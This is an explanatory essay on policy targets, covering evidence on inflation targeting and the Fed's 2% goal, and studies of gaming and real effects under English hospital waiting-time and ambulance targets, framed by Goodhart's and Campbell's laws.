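A central bank can't set inflation directly. The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, mainly adjusts the interest rate that banks charge each other for overnight loans. This affects prices only after a delay, so the Fed has to act on forecasts. If it expects inflation of 3% in two years at today's interest rate, and 2% at a slightly higher one, it has a reason to raise the rate now, even if prices are currently stable.

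The Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* sets a goal of 2% inflation over the longer run, measured by an index of consumer prices. The Fed also aims for maximum employment but gives no figure for it, because the maximum is "not directly measurable" and changes for reasons that have little to do with monetary policy. If the two goals conflict, officials consider how far the economy is from each and how long it might take to return to each. They publish no formula for weighing one against the other.

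Jerome Powell, then chair of the Fed, described a typical problem in his August 2025 speech *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*. New tariffs were pushing up the prices of some goods. He thought prices would probably rise only once, but that workers might demand higher wages to compensate and so keep inflation going. Meanwhile, job growth had slowed sharply. The 2% inflation target would help people judge the Fed's decision later, but officials still had to decide which forecast to believe and which risk was worse.

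### Countries with and without inflation targets

New Zealand adopted an inflation target in 1990, and other countries soon followed. Inflation then fell in nearly all of them, and many economists credited the targets. Ball and Sheridan (2004), in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, tested that explanation by comparing seven rich countries that adopted targets in the 1990s with 13 that didn't.

| Group | Average inflation, 1985 to the start of targeting | Average inflation afterwards | Fall |
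|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries with targets | 5.84% | 1.88% | 3.96 points |
| Thirteen countries without | 3.72% | 1.95% | 1.77 points |

For countries without targets, "afterwards" begins at the average date on which the others adopted them. Inflation fell by 2.19 percentage points more in the countries with targets, but it had also started higher there. Ball and Sheridan compare these countries to struggling baseball players who start sleeping next to their bats on a consultant's advice. The players' batting averages will probably improve anyway, because a very bad season is partly bad luck, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

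To allow for it, Ball and Sheridan included each country's starting inflation in their calculation. Their estimate of the change in inflation, in percentage points, was

1.12 − 0.55D − 0.78 × starting inflation

where D is 1 for a country with a target and 0 for one without. A country that started at 5.8% would therefore expect a fall of about 3.4 points without a target and 4.0 points with one. The remaining difference of 0.55 points could easily be chance (p = 0.14). New Zealand and Portugal, for example, both started above 10%. Inflation fell to 1.9% in New Zealand, which had a target, and to 3.5% in Portugal, which did not. Ball and Sheridan also found no clear benefit for the stability of inflation, economic growth or interest rates.

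Their result is weaker evidence against targets than it looks, because a sample of only 20 countries leaves a wide margin of error. Their figures are consistent with anything from a target lowering inflation by about 1.3 percentage points to raising it by 0.2. The Cambridge economist Petra Geraats used simulations to argue that such tests have too little statistical power to detect a benefit even if targeting has been highly effective.

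Mark Gertler, an economist who commented on the paper when it was published, raised a different problem. If high inflation leads countries to adopt targets, and the targets then bring inflation down, Ball and Sheridan's method would attribute much of that fall to the high starting point, because the countries that started high are largely the ones that adopted targets. Researchers could separate the two explanations only by studying countries that adopted targets for reasons unrelated to their inflation, and there may have been very few.

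He also thought most of the countries without inflation targets behaved much like those with them. Nine of the 13 had some other number to aim at. Eight were preparing to join the euro, which meant stabilising their exchange rates and meeting numerical conditions for entry, and Switzerland had a target for its money supply. Only the United States, Japan, Denmark and Norway had no announced rule. Ball and Sheridan found no systematic differences among these groups, but four countries are too few for a reliable comparison. The study is mainly evidence that inflation targets worked no better than a mixture of other targets.

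Results for poorer countries have been more favourable. In 2008 Carlos Eduardo Gonçalves and João Salles applied the same method to 36 emerging economies and found that inflation fell further and growth became steadier in those that adopted targets. A public target may matter more where people have less reason to trust the central bank. But economists still disagree about the overall record. *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting*, a recent review, concludes that targets have been given more credit than the evidence supports, and again raises regression to the mean as a possible explanation.

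### The inflation after 2021

Ball and Sheridan noted that the 1990s had been fairly calm, and that targets might prove useful when a shock as large as those of the 1970s arrived. Such a shock came after the pandemic, when many countries had their highest inflation in 40 years. According to Powell, the Fed expected inflation to subside fairly quickly and waited until 2022 to respond, then raised its interest rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months. By August 2025, US inflation had been above 2% for more than four years.

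The target didn't stop inflation from staying well above it for a long time. Powell argues that it helped afterwards because people still expected inflation to return to about 2% in the long run, so they had less reason to demand large pay rises. Inflation then fell most of the way back without the steep rise in unemployment that had followed earlier attempts to control it.

This fits the argument about credibility, but it's the Fed's own account of its performance, and Powell also credits the recovery of supply chains. Ball and Sheridan's comparison is hard to repeat for this period because by 2021 nearly every large, rich economy had a numerical inflation target. The Fed's target did make the failure easy to see, because anyone could compare inflation with 2%, whereas an outsider who thinks the Fed has fallen short of maximum employment first has to argue about what the maximum is.

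### A fixed number with a changing interpretation

The Fed adopted its 2% inflation goal in January 2012 and has kept it since, but has twice changed how it interprets the number. In its *Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2020), it said it would seek inflation that averages 2% over time, and that after a long period below 2% it would probably aim for inflation moderately above 2% for a time.

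The Fed's interest rate had been close to zero for seven years after the financial crisis of 2008, which left little room to cut it in a recession. Officials worried that if people came to expect very low inflation, real borrowing costs would rise and the economy would weaken further. Their promise to make up for low inflation later was meant to stop those expectations from falling.

The Brookings Institution, a think tank, pointed out in *What do changes in the Fed's longer-run goals and monetary strategy statement mean?* that the Fed didn't specify in its new rule the period over which it would average inflation or how far above 2% it would go. If inflation had been 1.5% for four years, for example, the rule didn't specify how many of those years to count or how large an overshoot should follow.

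| Interpretation of the 2% goal | What the bank aims for next |
|---|---|
| Past misses don't matter | 2% |
| Average over eight years | 2.5% for four years |
| Average over five years | 4% for one year |

All three banks had a 2% target. In 2025 the Fed went back to ignoring past misses. Powell said the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot had proved irrelevant, because the inflation that arrived a few months after the 2020 announcement was neither deliberate nor moderate. The Fed also dropped a sentence about responding to "shortfalls" from maximum employment, which some people had wrongly read as a promise never to act early against an overheating job market. The Fed said its review had not focused on the 2% goal itself.

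The Fed's history is a problem for the view that an aim must be completely fixed. The Fed revised its interpretation of its aim after finding that it had planned too narrowly for one kind of trouble, and it now reviews its strategy in public about every five years. But its history also shows why a defender of targets might want to keep the number fixed. Powell regards the commitment to 2% as a key reason inflation expectations held steady, and if the Fed had raised the target to 3% in 2022, people might have wondered whether 4% would be next.

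Policymakers also have to explain a numerical target. In August 2026, ABC News' *New Fed chair Warsh under pressure to clarify views on inflation* (2026) reported that Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, was saying much less than earlier chairs about the economy and inflation. People who set wages and prices therefore have less to help them interpret the Fed's inflation target.

### Hospital waiting lists in England and Scotland

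In 2000 the British government set targets for maximum waiting times for non-emergency hospital treatment in England. The limit was 18 months at first and fell in stages to six months by the end of 2005. Under a system that critics called "targets and terror", the government published each hospital's results, gave successful managers more freedom and could fire unsuccessful ones.

Scotland had recently gained control of its own health service and didn't adopt this system, so Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) used it as a comparison in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*. They measured how much waits changed in each country between 1997–99 and 2000–04, then subtracted the Scottish change from the English one. The difference is the effect of the policy if waits in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The table gives the changes in days, after allowing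 for a trend common to both countries.

| Patients' waits | Scotland | England | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Longer than 75% of waits | 0 | −11 | −11 |
| Longer than 90% of waits | +48 | −7 | −55 |
| Average | +12 | −1 | −13 |

By this estimate, the policy shortened the average wait by 13 days and one of the longest by 55. But most of the 55 days comes from waits getting longer in Scotland, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that the same would have happened in England without the policy. Propper and colleagues point out that waits also grew in Wales and Northern Ireland, which makes the assumption more believable. In a companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), they found that long waits became less common in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the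 size of the effect differed between the two.

Scotland also had a target, a maximum wait of 12 months throughout the period when England's was 18, and later lowered it to nine. But it didn't publish each hospital's waits or punish managers who missed the limit. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) makes a similar comparison of England with Wales. The main difference between the two after 2001 was what happened to hospitals that failed. These studies therefore mostly test whether consequences make a target more effective, and they suggest that a target without consequences may do very little.

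Under the multitask model, hospitals would neglect whatever the target left out. Propper and colleagues looked for this and found little sign of it. English hospitals admitted about 11% more non-emergency patients than they would have without the target, and they did not cut emergency admissions or send people home sooner. Patients were no more likely to die within 30 days of admission, and heart attack patients were less likely to.

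The study found that managers under pressure removed people from the list. For each extra percentage point of a hospital's patients who were about to exceed the limit, the hospital treated about 40 more people in the next quarter. It also took about 14 off the list and suspended about eight, which paused the count of their waiting time. Some of them may no longer have needed treatment, but the study couldn't follow those who never reached a hospital, the people the policy was most likely to have harmed.

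England also increased its health spending during these years. Allowing for the extra money and staff made the estimated effect of the targets slightly larger, so the spending can't easily explain the shorter waits. But Propper and colleagues think that reorganising a hospital is easier when money is plentiful, and that staff may have worked harder because nearly everyone agreed long waits were a problem. The same targets might do less in a service that had no spare money or whose staff disliked the goal.

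### Ambulances that arrived in just under eight minutes

English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some managed only 40% before the government began rating them on this target, but by early 2003 even the worst managed nearly 70%. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, ask how much of this improvement was real.

A government inspectorate found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the eight-minute limit. In some services, the number of ambulances arriving in each successive minute jumped just before eight minutes and dropped sharply just after. It should rise and fall fairly smoothly if nobody adjusts the records. Services also disagreed about when to start the clock and which calls counted. Some classed fewer than 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening, and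 others more than 50%.

These managers knew that the ambulance had been late, so this was gaming, not surrogation. Other responses changed what happened to patients. Some services reportedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people in time. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four-hour limit for emergency departments began only when patients came in. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, which is probably an underestimate.

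Official figures for emergency departments also looked better than patients' reports. In 2004–05, 96% of patients spent less than four hours there according to the official figures, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so patients' experience seems to have improved, though less than the official figures suggested.

Nobody knows how common gaming was, because there was no systematic audit of the records. Inspectors spot-checked 41 NHS trusts (the local organisations that run hospitals and other services) and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood suspect that ministers preferred not to look harder, since they too wanted the targets to succeed. They compare this to the Soviet Union, where the officials who supervised factories depended on the same production figures as the factory directors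 and often helped to disguise failure.

Soviet directors also had a reason to limit their output. A director who could beat the plan by 25% would be wise to beat it by only 5%, because planners would base next year's plan on this year's output. England partly avoided this problem by giving every hospital the same target, but a hospital that has already met a uniform target gains nothing by improving further.

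### When a distorted measure still helps patients

Results can cluster just inside a limit without anyone having falsified them. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) used records from 2011 to 2013 and found a very large spike in waits at the four-hour limit in English emergency departments. They compared the actual pattern of waits with an estimate of the pattern without the limit. Doctors seemed to have hurried the patients who would otherwise have waited slightly too long, shortening their waits by 19 minutes on average.

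The limit also distorted treatment. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital, apparently in some cases just to meet the limit. Hospital computers changed the colour of a patient's name as the limit approached, and one medical student said staff referred to patients by how long they had been there. This resembles the value capture that Nguyen describes, because a doctor in such a department could easily come to see patients mainly in terms of how long they had been there.

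Yet patients whose waits the limit affected were 14% less likely to die within 30 days. To separate the possible causes, Gruber and colleagues compared patients by how much the limit shortened their waits and by how much it raised their chance of admission. Deaths fell more where waits had shortened more, but didn't vary with admissions, so they think the faster treatment saved lives. The result depends on the patients doctors hurried being otherwise similar to the rest. They were similar in the characteristics the researchers could check, but doctors may notice things about patients that they don't record.

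### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

People often sum up such cases with Goodhart's law, in the form "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart originally made a narrower point when writing about British attempts to control inflation through the money supply. In the passage that Bevan and Hood quote, he said that a pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody relies on it to control events.

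Suppose that for many years spending has risen by about 1% whenever a certain kind of bank deposit has risen by 1%. A government that wants to slow spending limits those deposits. Banks and their customers then move money into accounts that the limit doesn't cover, and spending carries on as before. The deposit figures are still accurate, but deposits no longer rise and fall with spending.

In the 1970s, while writing about how to evaluate social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions about society, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor.

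The ambulance services that altered their response times corrupted the number, and the eye clinic distorted the activity, both of which Campbell warned about. The clinic also fits Goodhart's law. A short wait for a first appointment may once have been a fair sign of a well-run clinic, but it stopped being one when managers began cancelling other appointments to achieve it.

The national waiting lists and the four-hour limit fit these laws less well. Managers manipulated both, but actual waits fell, and health didn't worsen among the patients researchers could follow. Neither law predicts how much damage a target will do, so a government can't use either law to decide whether to adopt a target.

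Inflation targets seem less exposed to both problems. Stable prices are much closer than the money supply to what people want from a central bank. The Fed also doesn't compile the price index used to judge it, whereas ambulance services recorded their own times.

Propper and Gruber and their colleagues could tell whether patients benefited because they had death records, which were not part of the waiting targets. A government that judges its policy only by the targeted number can't tell a hospital that treats people faster from one that has edited its waiting list. Bevan and Hood therefore recommend independent audits and more visits by inspectors. They would also make the checks less predictable, like speed cameras that drivers know about but that may not be switched on. This would weaken accountability, since outsiders couldn't see in advance exactly how the government would judge each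 hospital. To address this, Bevan and Hood propose publishing the procedure beforehand and the details afterwards.
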